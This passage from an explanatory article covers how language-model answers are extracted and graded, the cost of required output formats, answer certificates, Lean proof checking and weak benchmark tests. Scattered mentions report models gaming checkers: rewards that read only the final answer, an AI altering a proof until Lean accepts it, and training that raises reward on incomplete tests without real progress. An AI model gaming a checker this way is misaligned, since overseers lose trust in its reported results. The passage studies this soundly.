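A program can also find the right slot but misread a clear number in it. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied this with MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. They started with an extraction rule from Kaggle, a data-science site. The rule finds the word for "Answer" in the relevant language, removes all commas from the text that follows and takes the last number, treating a full stop as a decimal point.

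This works for English numbers, but many languages use commas, full stops and spaces differently. The Kaggle code would give these results:

| What the model writes | What it means | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | two thousand | 2000 |
| 2.000 | two thousand | 2 |
| 2 000 | two thousand | 000 |
| 18,00 | eighteen | 1800 |

GPT-5's score in French rose from 80.0% to 90.0% on the same questions under a more tolerant rule. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 often wrote Bengali numerals, which the Kaggle rule didn't convert to the digits in the key. Its score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 86.4% under the more tolerant rule. A person could have read the answers easily, as with the gel-pen ballots in Napa County.

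Most of the remaining errors in French came from mistranslated or ambiguous questions. After Peter and colleagues corrected these, GPT-5 reached 98.4%, close to its 99.6% in English. The first results alone would have suggested that the model was much worse at maths in French than in English. The new extraction rule drops two zeros after a comma or full stop because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. Peter and colleagues warn that other tasks would need a revised rule.

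### Forcing the model to fill the slot

Constrained decoding prevents a model from missing the slot. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability, p. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero. It then rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

- p′(token) = p(token) / Z, if the format allows the token
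- p′(token) = 0, if it does not

Here Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the format allows only A or B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.20 and all other text 0.50. Then Z is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so A rises to 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 and B to 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

With constrained decoding, a program can always read the output by the rules of the format, unless a length limit cuts it off, for example before the closing bracket of a JSON record. Constrained decoding is the counterpart of a machine that marks ballots for voters.

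But the constraint provides no evidence that A is right. A was one and a half times as likely as B beforehand, and it still is. The blocked half may have included useful responses, such as "Neither" or a note that the question lacked a figure, or a harmless opening such as "The answer is". Someone who sees only the 0.60 can't tell these cases apart and may overestimate the model's confidence.

When an answer takes several tokens, the rescaling can also change how likely the answers are relative to each other. Suppose the only allowed answers are 36 and 40, and the model writes one digit at a time. It gives 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each as the first digit. After a 3, it gives 6 a probability of 10%, and after a 4, it gives 0 a probability of 90%. Without the constraint, the model would write 36 in 5% of cases and 40 in 45%, so 40 is nine times as likely. With the constraint, the first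 digit leaves only one option for the second, so each answer has a probability of 50%.

Even when a model writes a valid letter without being forced to, it may have chosen that letter for reasons unrelated to the question. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options, and picked one option at random as correct, so a model should get about 25% right. Before each question, they showed the model five examples with answers, and they moved the correct option to a chosen position in both the examples and the question.

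Some models then scored above 95%, evidently by following the pattern in the examples. The researchers next replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option, and a second program matched that text to the list. Several models fell to about 25%, though others stayed around 50%. The letters were easy to read, but the scores based on them had largely measured the models' ability to spot a pattern.

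### What answer slots lack compared with a mark form

The design rules for mark forms show where answer slots are weak. The table compares a slot that a prompt merely requests with one that constrained decoding enforces:

| Design rule | Requested slot | Enforced slot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | Partly met, since the slot can be missing or appear twice | Met |
| Few kinds of mark | Met for letters, less so for numbers | Met if the format restricts the contents |
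| Wide gap between a mark and a blank | Not met, since any text in the slot can count as an answer | Not met, since the slot is always full |
| Reject zone | Usually missing | Usually missing |
| Doubtful answers go back to the writer | Possible, but often left out | Possible, but often left out |
| Built-in check of the whole sheet | Usually missing | Partly met, since a missing bracket reveals an incomplete record |
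| Published specification | Varies | Met if developers publish the format |

The missing reject zone is the most serious gap. When a program can't find an answer, it could set the response aside, as the IBM 1231 diverted a doubtful sheet. But according to Nowak and colleagues, standard protocols for multiple-choice benchmarks choose an option at random. With four options, this marks about a quarter of the unreadable responses correct. The extraction rule that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested counts them all as wrong. Under both rules, the final score doesn't show which answers were doubtful.

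Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tried something close to a reject zone. They passed responses without a readable answer to a small language model they had trained to compare answers with the key. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the share of correct verdicts from 88.8% to 90.5%. Passing every response to the small model raised it to 97.7%. Most of the errors therefore came from responses where the program had found something in the slot and treated it as a clear answer.

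A useful reject zone would have to cover more than empty slots. A program could also set aside a response with two different boxed answers, a letter that isn't among the options, or an AIME answer above 999. These checks are easy to run because they don't require the answer key. They would not catch a number such as 2.000 that the program reads as 2, since 2 is an acceptable answer.

A doubtful answer should be easier to send back to a model than to a voter, because the model is still available after the count. Peter and colleagues nevertheless queried each model only once, which is simpler and treats every model alike. If a model answers the question again, its answer may change, so it is safer to show the model its earlier response and ask it only to copy the final answer into the slot.

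A slot also needs an option for leaving the question blank, such as "none", which the program can record as a blank. A format that allows only A or B forces the model to choose one. In the earlier example, suppose 0.10 of the blocked probability belonged to the word "none". If the format also allows "none", A gets 0.50, B about 0.33 and "none" about 0.17.

Allowing blanks isn't enough if the scoring discourages them. On the AIME, a blank and a wrong answer both earn nothing, so a candidate never loses by guessing. RLVR's rewards of 1 and 0 give a model the same incentive to guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses c points and a blank still earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only if p exceeds c / (1 + c). With a penalty of a third of a point, a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average. With a penalty of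 a full point, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong.

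## What a required format costs the model

An answer slot makes an answer easier to read, but a model may answer less accurately when it has to fill one. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same tasks with and without a required format. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in ordinary text but 49% when the prompt specified JSON with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%.

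The order of the fields explained part of the drop in performance. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put "answer" before "reason" in every response, so it gave its answer before reasoning through the problem. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, a strict format sometimes helped. Most models did about as well as in free text if they answered freely first and then converted the answer to the required format.

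Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not comparable. One told Llama to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Kurt found that structured output scored slightly higher on all three reasoning tasks, including 78% against 77% on school maths. These differences are small, and Kurt's employer, .txt, develops software for structured output. But the objection was fair, and later experiments took more care to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the constraint.

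### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the tax as a subtraction:

- format tax = score in free text − score in the required format

A required format can lower a model's performance in two ways. Asking for the format in the prompt may change how the model works through the problem, and constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, may do further harm. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues tested the same prompts with and without constrained decoding.

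The study tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four closed-weight models, which are available only through a company's service. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate science questions and 500 logic puzzles.

The open-weight models had 144 comparisons with free text, of which 72 showed statistically significant losses and 4 showed significant gains. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the 5% level used. Maths had 40 of the losses, logic 26 and science 6, although the smaller science set also made losses harder to detect.

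Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Asking for the format therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost, and enforcing it for 1.6. But enforcing it made the output much easier to read, raising the share of responses in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

Some of the accuracy loss that Lee and colleagues first measured came from their extraction program, which missed correct maths answers in formatted responses, such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the key had "3,5,7". When a model judge replaced the program, the average loss on maths fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

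The remaining loss may come from models cutting their working short. Responses in a required format were shorter than free-form responses in 71% of cases, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it held for all six open-weight models.

Among the closed-weight models, the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on average without constrained decoding and 8.0 with it. Three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average without the constraint.

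GPT-5.4 nano was an exception once the constraint was on. Its maths accuracy rose slightly in JSON but fell by 59.4 points in XML and 28.7 in LaTeX. Instead of doing the calculation, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which a program could read but which were worthless as answers. GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same XML prompt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output covered only JSON.

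On 500 writing tasks, asking for LaTeX also lowered the quality scores of five models by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The scores, which came from a model judge, hardly changed when the researchers removed the markup and had the judge score the prose alone. This suggests that the drop wasn't simply a penalty for the markup.

### Long forms and short budgets

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) attributes the loss to writing the structure before the reasoning is finished. The main experiment used 100 hard competition maths problems and a 1,774-character JSON prompt. The model had to restate the problem, list the known values, plan an approach, verify each step and fill in several other fields.

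A prompt this long could do harm through its length alone, so Fan added a control that asked for the same content in prose. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 36.2 points in all, only 8.0 of which appeared in the prose control. But most of its loss came from Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON responses. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku reached 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its free-text score. GPT-4o-mini never reached the original limit, and raising it barely helped. Fan attributes GPT-4o-mini's 28.0-point loss to reasoning and formatting competing for the model's limited capacity.

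When Fan told the models to solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards, Haiku recovered 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini 87%. This fits the explanation. It fits less well with Fan's finding that both models did about as well as in free text when the JSON form had only a reasoning field and an answer field. They were still reasoning inside JSON, so the long list of fields must have caused most of the loss.

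Fan also concludes that models with spare capacity can follow a required format without losing accuracy. The evidence for this is shaky. Sonnet scored 93% with the long form in one batch of tests but 60% and 63% in later reruns, which Fan attributes to changes in Anthropic's service. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 AIME problems when it had to use JSON. This net loss of seven problems could be due to chance.

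### The same prompt with and without the constraint

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and expected format the same and varied only the constraint. They used ten open models to solve the tasks and an eleventh to extract answers. They distinguished a format constraint, which enforces only the structure, from a validity constraint, which excludes impossible answers. For the last-letter task with four names, the validity constraint allowed only four-letter answers.

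Constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding throughout, and the validity constraint improved scores more consistently than the format constraint. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came on the last-letter task, where Llama 3 reasoned freely and then wrote its answer in JSON. It scored 53.6% both without a constraint and with the format constraint alone, and the validity constraint raised this to 71.0%. In one response, the reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but without the validity constraint the model answered "oya". The constraint required a fourth letter, so the model wrote "oyaa".

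Some of the gains in JSON were even larger, but mostly because the parser could read more of the answers. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, went from 0% to 86.7% on school maths with both constraints, because the parser had accepted only 0.2% of its unconstrained responses. The parser rejected correct JSON if the model put an explanation before it or wrapped it in Markdown code formatting. A more tolerant parser could have read many of these answers.

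Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, once the reasoning is written, a constraint can't lower the probability of the right answer if the format permits it, because blocking other tokens can only leave more probability for the permitted ones. But a wrong answer can gain more than the right one, as in the earlier example, where the constraint made both answers more likely but raised the probability of 36 far more than that of 40. The proof doesn't cover a format that changes the reasoning itself, which is where most of the tax seems to arise.

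### How far the experiments agree

In all three papers, reasoning freely before formatting was usually the safer choice. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a second call that only reformatted a free answer significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Fan's models recovered most of their losses in the same way. With constraints on, all nine models that Nguyen and colleagues tested on school maths did at least as well reasoning before the JSON as inside it, with gains of 0 to 12.4 points. There were exceptions on other tasks. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 3.2 points higher on the last-letter task when it reasoned inside the JSON.

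Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's main test and none in Lee and colleagues', which used a form with two fields and allowed 8,192 tokens. When Fan used a short form or allowed more tokens, the results were much closer to Lee and colleagues'.

Only two of the papers have evidence on constrained decoding, which enforces a schema token by token, because Fan didn't test it. Lee and colleagues found a small loss and Nguyen and colleagues found a gain, and the difference in scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer even in a broken format, whereas Nguyen and colleagues required the exact format. If a valid format was equally common among right and wrong answers in Lee and colleagues' data, about 32% of the unconstrained responses would have been both valid and right, compared with 51% of the constrained ones, so strict scoring would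 turn their small loss into a large gain.

A newer experiment doesn't fit this account so easily. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave three open models 200 school maths problems and found that the constraint cost more than the request:

| Models | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, average (Lee and colleagues) | 61.5 | 57.3 | 55.7 |
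| Qwen3-8B (Verma) | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b (Verma) | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Verma) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Most of the disagreement comes from Llama, which lost 25.3 points when the decoder enforced JSON. This may be because Llama wrote its working before the JSON when it was free to, and the constraint prevented that. The test is small, but it is a good reason to measure how much a particular form lowers a particular model's score before relying on either.

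Verma also tested whether models could call the right software function with the right arguments. Enforcing the format raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama's calls were all valid without enforcement, and its share of correct calls stayed at 55.5% with it.

### Why an answer needs room for working

A mathematical result explains why an answer slot with no room for reasoning can be so harmful. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it writes each token. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. A model that may only answer "yes" or "no" gets one such pass, however large the problem is.

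*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can handle. Most computer scientists believe that this class excludes the problem of deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets, though nobody has proved it. A larger map may need a longer chain of steps, with each street leading to the next. If the model may write notes first, every token adds another pass through the model, and it can follow the streets one at a time.

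The result concerns problems of unlimited size, so a model may still answer correctly for a small map in one pass. It applies best to forms that ask for only the answer. It doesn't explain a loss of accuracy with JSON that has a reasoning field, because the model can write intermediate steps there. When Fan's prompt allowed GPT-4o only an answer field, its accuracy on hard maths fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, and adding a reasoning field brought it back to 58.7%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when it had to reply with a function call, which in practice left out the reasoning. Sonnet and Haiku lost no accuracy with the answer-only prompt, possibly because they wrote out their working anyway.

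### Reason first, then fill the slot

The practical rule is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. For "What is 15% of 240?", this works as follows:

1. The model works through the sum in free text.
2. It writes a marker that ends the reasoning.
3. The software turns on the constraint, which allows only a JSON record with a whole number in the answer field.
4. The model fills in 36, and a program reads it.

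*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposed doing this in a single response, with certain tokens triggering the switch. This approach added fewer than 15 tokens in the later experiments on constrained decoding. Making a second call to format the answer is simpler to set up but roughly doubles the number of tokens.

Many current models already reason in a separate block before their visible answer. Turning on this reasoning improved 43 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons but worsened 11, so it was riskier than a second call to the model. It also didn't remove the loss in writing quality.

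Switching from free reasoning to a constrained answer can fail if the model never finishes reasoning. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) constrains the answer only after the reasoning block closes, and records an empty answer if the model runs out of tokens first. A program can at least detect the empty answer and set it aside instead of guessing.

If everything has to go into one JSON record, the reasoning field should come before the answer field, and the record should have few other fields. This matters less for simple classification, which requires little reasoning.

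### What a checker misses when it reads only the slot

The drawback of this rule is that the checker reads the slot and not the reasoning. If the model reaches 36 by two mistakes that cancel out, the answer still matches the key. The checker is right to accept the answer, but treating the match as evidence that the model can do the sum would be misleading.

In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the correct option in a question about magnets, although it had said that two facing south poles attract. In RLVR training, a checker that reads only the option letter would give this response full reward. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark that includes right answers with flawed derivations, warns that such rewards encourage models to exploit the checker instead of reasoning properly.

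A reasoning error doesn't always undermine the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 responses with a correct final answer and at least one reasoning error. In 22 of them, the model had repaired the error or left it in an abandoned attempt, or the error didn't affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. None of the errors was visible from the final answer, so an answer key would not have helped a checker find them.

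How much a flawed argument behind a correct answer matters depends on what the check is for. It doesn't matter to someone who only needs the number. But when the check is used to train a model, or to predict how it will do on new problems, the same flaw may lead to wrong answers on other problems. Developers can store the reasoning next to the answer slot and have someone read a sample, although making that reasoning easy to follow has its own drawback.

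## Answers that carry their own proof

An answer slot lets a program read an answer, but the program still needs an answer key to judge it. For some questions, the model can remove the need for a key by filling a second slot with a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer. The checker then uses a small part of the model's working instead of ignoring all of it.

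Some answers contain all the information needed to check them. A program can confirm that 15% of 240 is 36 by checking that 36 × 100 and 15 × 240 both equal 3,600. It can also check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. But if a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, the number alone doesn't show whether a larger common divisor exists.

### Certifying algorithms

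A certifying algorithm produces a certificate with every answer. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, describe it in terms of an input x, an answer y and a certificate w. A checker receives all three and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct answer for x. Someone first has to prove a theorem that connects the certificate with the answer:

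- If x is a valid input and (x, y, w) passes the check, then y is a correct answer for x.

One proof of this theorem covers every possible input, whereas an answer key has to list each answer separately.

In the divisor example, x is the pair 252 and 198, y is 18, and w is the pair 4 and −5, which stands for the equation 18 = 4·252 − 5·198. The checker does three small sums:

1. 252 ÷ 18 = 14 with no remainder, so 18 divides 252.
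2. 198 ÷ 18 = 11 with no remainder, so 18 divides 198.
3. 4·252 − 5·198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18, so the equation holds.

The two divisions show that 18 is a common divisor, and the equation shows that there is no larger one. If d divides both 252 and 198, it also divides 4·252 and 5·198, and therefore their difference, 18. So d can't be larger than 18.

Wrong answers fail at least one of these checks. The number 9 divides both 252 and 198, but no certificate can satisfy the equation for 9. Since 252 and 198 are both multiples of 18, adding or subtracting their multiples always gives a multiple of 18. The number 36 can satisfy the equation, since 8·252 − 10·198 = 36, but it doesn't divide 198.

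A model can find the 4 and the −5 with Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

- 252 = 1·198 + 54
- 198 = 3·54 + 36
- 54 = 1·36 + 18
- 36 = 2·18

The last nonzero remainder is 18. Working backwards, 18 = 54 − 36 = 54 − (198 − 3·54) = 4·54 − 198 = 4·(252 − 198) − 198 = 4·252 − 5·198. The checker doesn't need this derivation. It would accept 4 and −5 even if the model had guessed them, and it would also accept 15 and −19, because 15·252 − 19·198 is also 18.

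The checker can still reject a right answer. If the model gives 18 with the certificate 4 and −4, the sum is 216 and the check fails. As Alkassar and colleagues point out, a rejection means that either the answer is wrong or the certificate doesn't prove it. But the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as long as the theorem and the checker itself are correct. A false rejection is also easier to repair than a false acceptance, because the program can request another certificate from the model.

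With numbers this small, recomputing the divisor would be about as quick as checking it. The main gain from checking is that the user has to trust only three sums, not the program or model that produced the answer.

### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. Mathematicians would draw this as a graph, with a point for each guest and a line for each quarrel. They would then ask whether the graph has a two-colouring, which means a way to colour every point red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

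If the answer is yes, the seating plan is the certificate. The checker goes through the list of quarrels and confirms that each pair sits at different tables.

A "no" needs a different certificate, because failing to find a plan may only mean that the search was poor. The certificate can be an odd cycle, which is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Say Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with Dev, Dev with Eve, and Eve with Ann. If Ann sits at table 1, Ben must sit at table 2, Carla at 1, Dev at 2 and Eve at 1, the same table as Ann. The checker only has to find these five quarrels on the list and confirm that five is odd. The other guests don't matter, even if there are 500, because adding people can't remove the conflict.

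Every graph has either a two-colouring or an odd cycle, so a correct program can always supply one of the two certificates.

According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019), an early version of LEDA, a software library for problems of this kind, included a program that wrongly reported that some graphs could not be drawn without crossing lines. In response, the developers rewrote the library around 1995 to produce certificates. By 2010 nobody had found an error in its graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use. Some of this improvement may have come from the rewriting itself rather than from the certificates.

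The checkers were much simpler than the programs they checked. One LEDA program finds the largest set of pairs of points in a graph such that a line joins each pair and no point belongs to two pairs. It has 330 lines of code, and its description and correctness proof take up more than 20 pages. Its checker fits on one page, and the developers considered it too simple to be wrong. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove the checker correct, they found that it never confirmed that the proposed pairs were in the graph, so it could have accepted wrong answers. They could fix the checker and prove it correct, whereas Abdulaziz and colleagues recall that verifying the full program looked like several years' work for one person.

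### What Lean's kernel checks

A mathematical proof is a certificate for a theorem, but checking an ordinary written proof takes an expert. A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Lean, one of the main tools for this, includes a language for writing formal proofs and software for checking them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, traces it to Leonardo de Moura's work at Microsoft in 2013. Lean's users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

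Lean checks a proof as follows:

1. A person or an AI system writes a statement and a proof. The proof can call on tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps.
2. Lean expands the proof into a complete list of steps, each based on a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem.
3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that each step follows from the ones it uses.
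4. The kernel accepts the proof if every step is valid and the result is exactly the stated theorem.

For example, one rule allows the step from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". In the divisor proof, P could be "d divides both 252 and 198" and Q could be "d divides 18". The kernel has to check that P is the same in both statements, which requires no insight.

A longer proof therefore takes more time and memory to check, but the individual checks are no harder. The rules for a valid step don't depend on who wrote the proof. A faulty tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

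The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 it accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Developers have fixed both bugs. Paulson (2026) concludes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck wastes memory, and says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the original kernel missed.

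But the current version of nanoda already had its fix when the kernel bug was discovered, so it would probably have rejected the false proof. Stored proofs can also be rechecked as better checkers appear. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory is contradictory. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer.

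### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second would need about 590 eight-hour days to read it.

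The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It applied four criteria that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, had set out nine days earlier:

| Question | What the community found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
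| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. |

The statement is short. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version for Mathlib before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

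In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and Lean's kernel accepted every one. The proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The nanoda kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof, but he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

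The check took far less time than a human reading would. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. On large computers, nanoda checked it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support a construction used in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined" rather than as a rejection, much as a mark reader diverts a sheet it can't read. The newer version accepted the proof.

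On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein found that its theorem statements were identical to the originals and that six kernels accepted it.

The certificate has established that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't give an explanation people can follow. Rubinstein has been writing one with the help of several AI models. The 22 November draft had 265 pages and still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it did not prove outright. The lack of a complete explanation matters to mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere, but not to someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis holds.

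### What stays outside the kernel

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Xena shows an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, since the kernel will correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. For example, an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. People noticed this only after the system had found a trivial proof.

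Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line because Mathlib already contained the necessary definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that the company Axiom has formalised, depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

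Readers can also misunderstand which theorem the code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who sees Lean code next to a paper could easily assume so.

A written proof can be wrong even when the formal proof that accompanies it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match its written one. When an AI system translates an argument into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem is still true, but readers can't rely on the written proof.

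Mistaken statements also affect the tests that developers use to measure AI systems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the results of automatic checks on five benchmarks of Lean problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems in all.

The number of findings isn't an error rate, because the versions overlap, one problem can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. The largest group, 1,518 findings, concerned possible division by zero. Lean defines 2 ÷ 0 as 0, and for natural numbers it also defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without causing an error message.

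For 398 of the findings, a computer could prove that something was wrong. In some cases it found a counterexample to the statement, and in others it showed that the assumptions contradicted each other, which makes a theorem worthless because anything follows from a contradiction. More than half of the 398 came from one benchmark, ProverBench.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such faults can raise or lower scores. They tested two AI provers on 20 statements with proven faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

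Language models are of limited help in finding these mistakes. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to compare formal statements with the original problems, it found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person would still have to check them.

It is safest for the person asking the question to write the formal statement, or at least approve it, before the model starts on the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among them. A separate tool then checks that the finished proof proves exactly that statement. This prevents the model from changing the question, but it can't correct a question that was wrong from the start.

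### Software tests as partial certificates

Programmers rarely prove their code correct and usually rely on tests instead. Passed tests are a partial certificate, because they cover only a sample of the program's behaviour.

Suppose a program is meant to find greatest common divisors, and its three tests are 4 and 6, 9 and 12, and 10 and 15, with expected answers 2, 3 and 5. A program that subtracts the smaller number from the larger passes all three. But for 252 and 198 it returns 54, which divides neither number. A certificate for each answer would have exposed the error the first time it occurred.

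More tests help, but they never cover everything. If a program fails on a fraction f of its inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is:

- chance of passing = (1 − f)ⁿ

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. People usually choose tests by hand, so they may miss a rare kind of input altogether.

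Gupta and Joshi collected measurements of how often wrong programs pass. When researchers expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, the pass rates of AI models fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. For MBPP, another set of problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection found that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger set had faults too.

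An audit of SWE-bench Verified, separate from OpenAI's, searched for incorrect changes that would pass the tests and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure measures how many tasks have weak tests, not how often a model's ordinary mistakes pass them.

Adding tests doesn't always help. In the same audit, language models wrote new tests to catch wrong solutions that the existing tests had accepted, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

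Passing tests can also give a false impression of progress. In one experiment in the survey, training with incomplete tests raised the reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed the results on separate problems.

### Which questions can have a certificate

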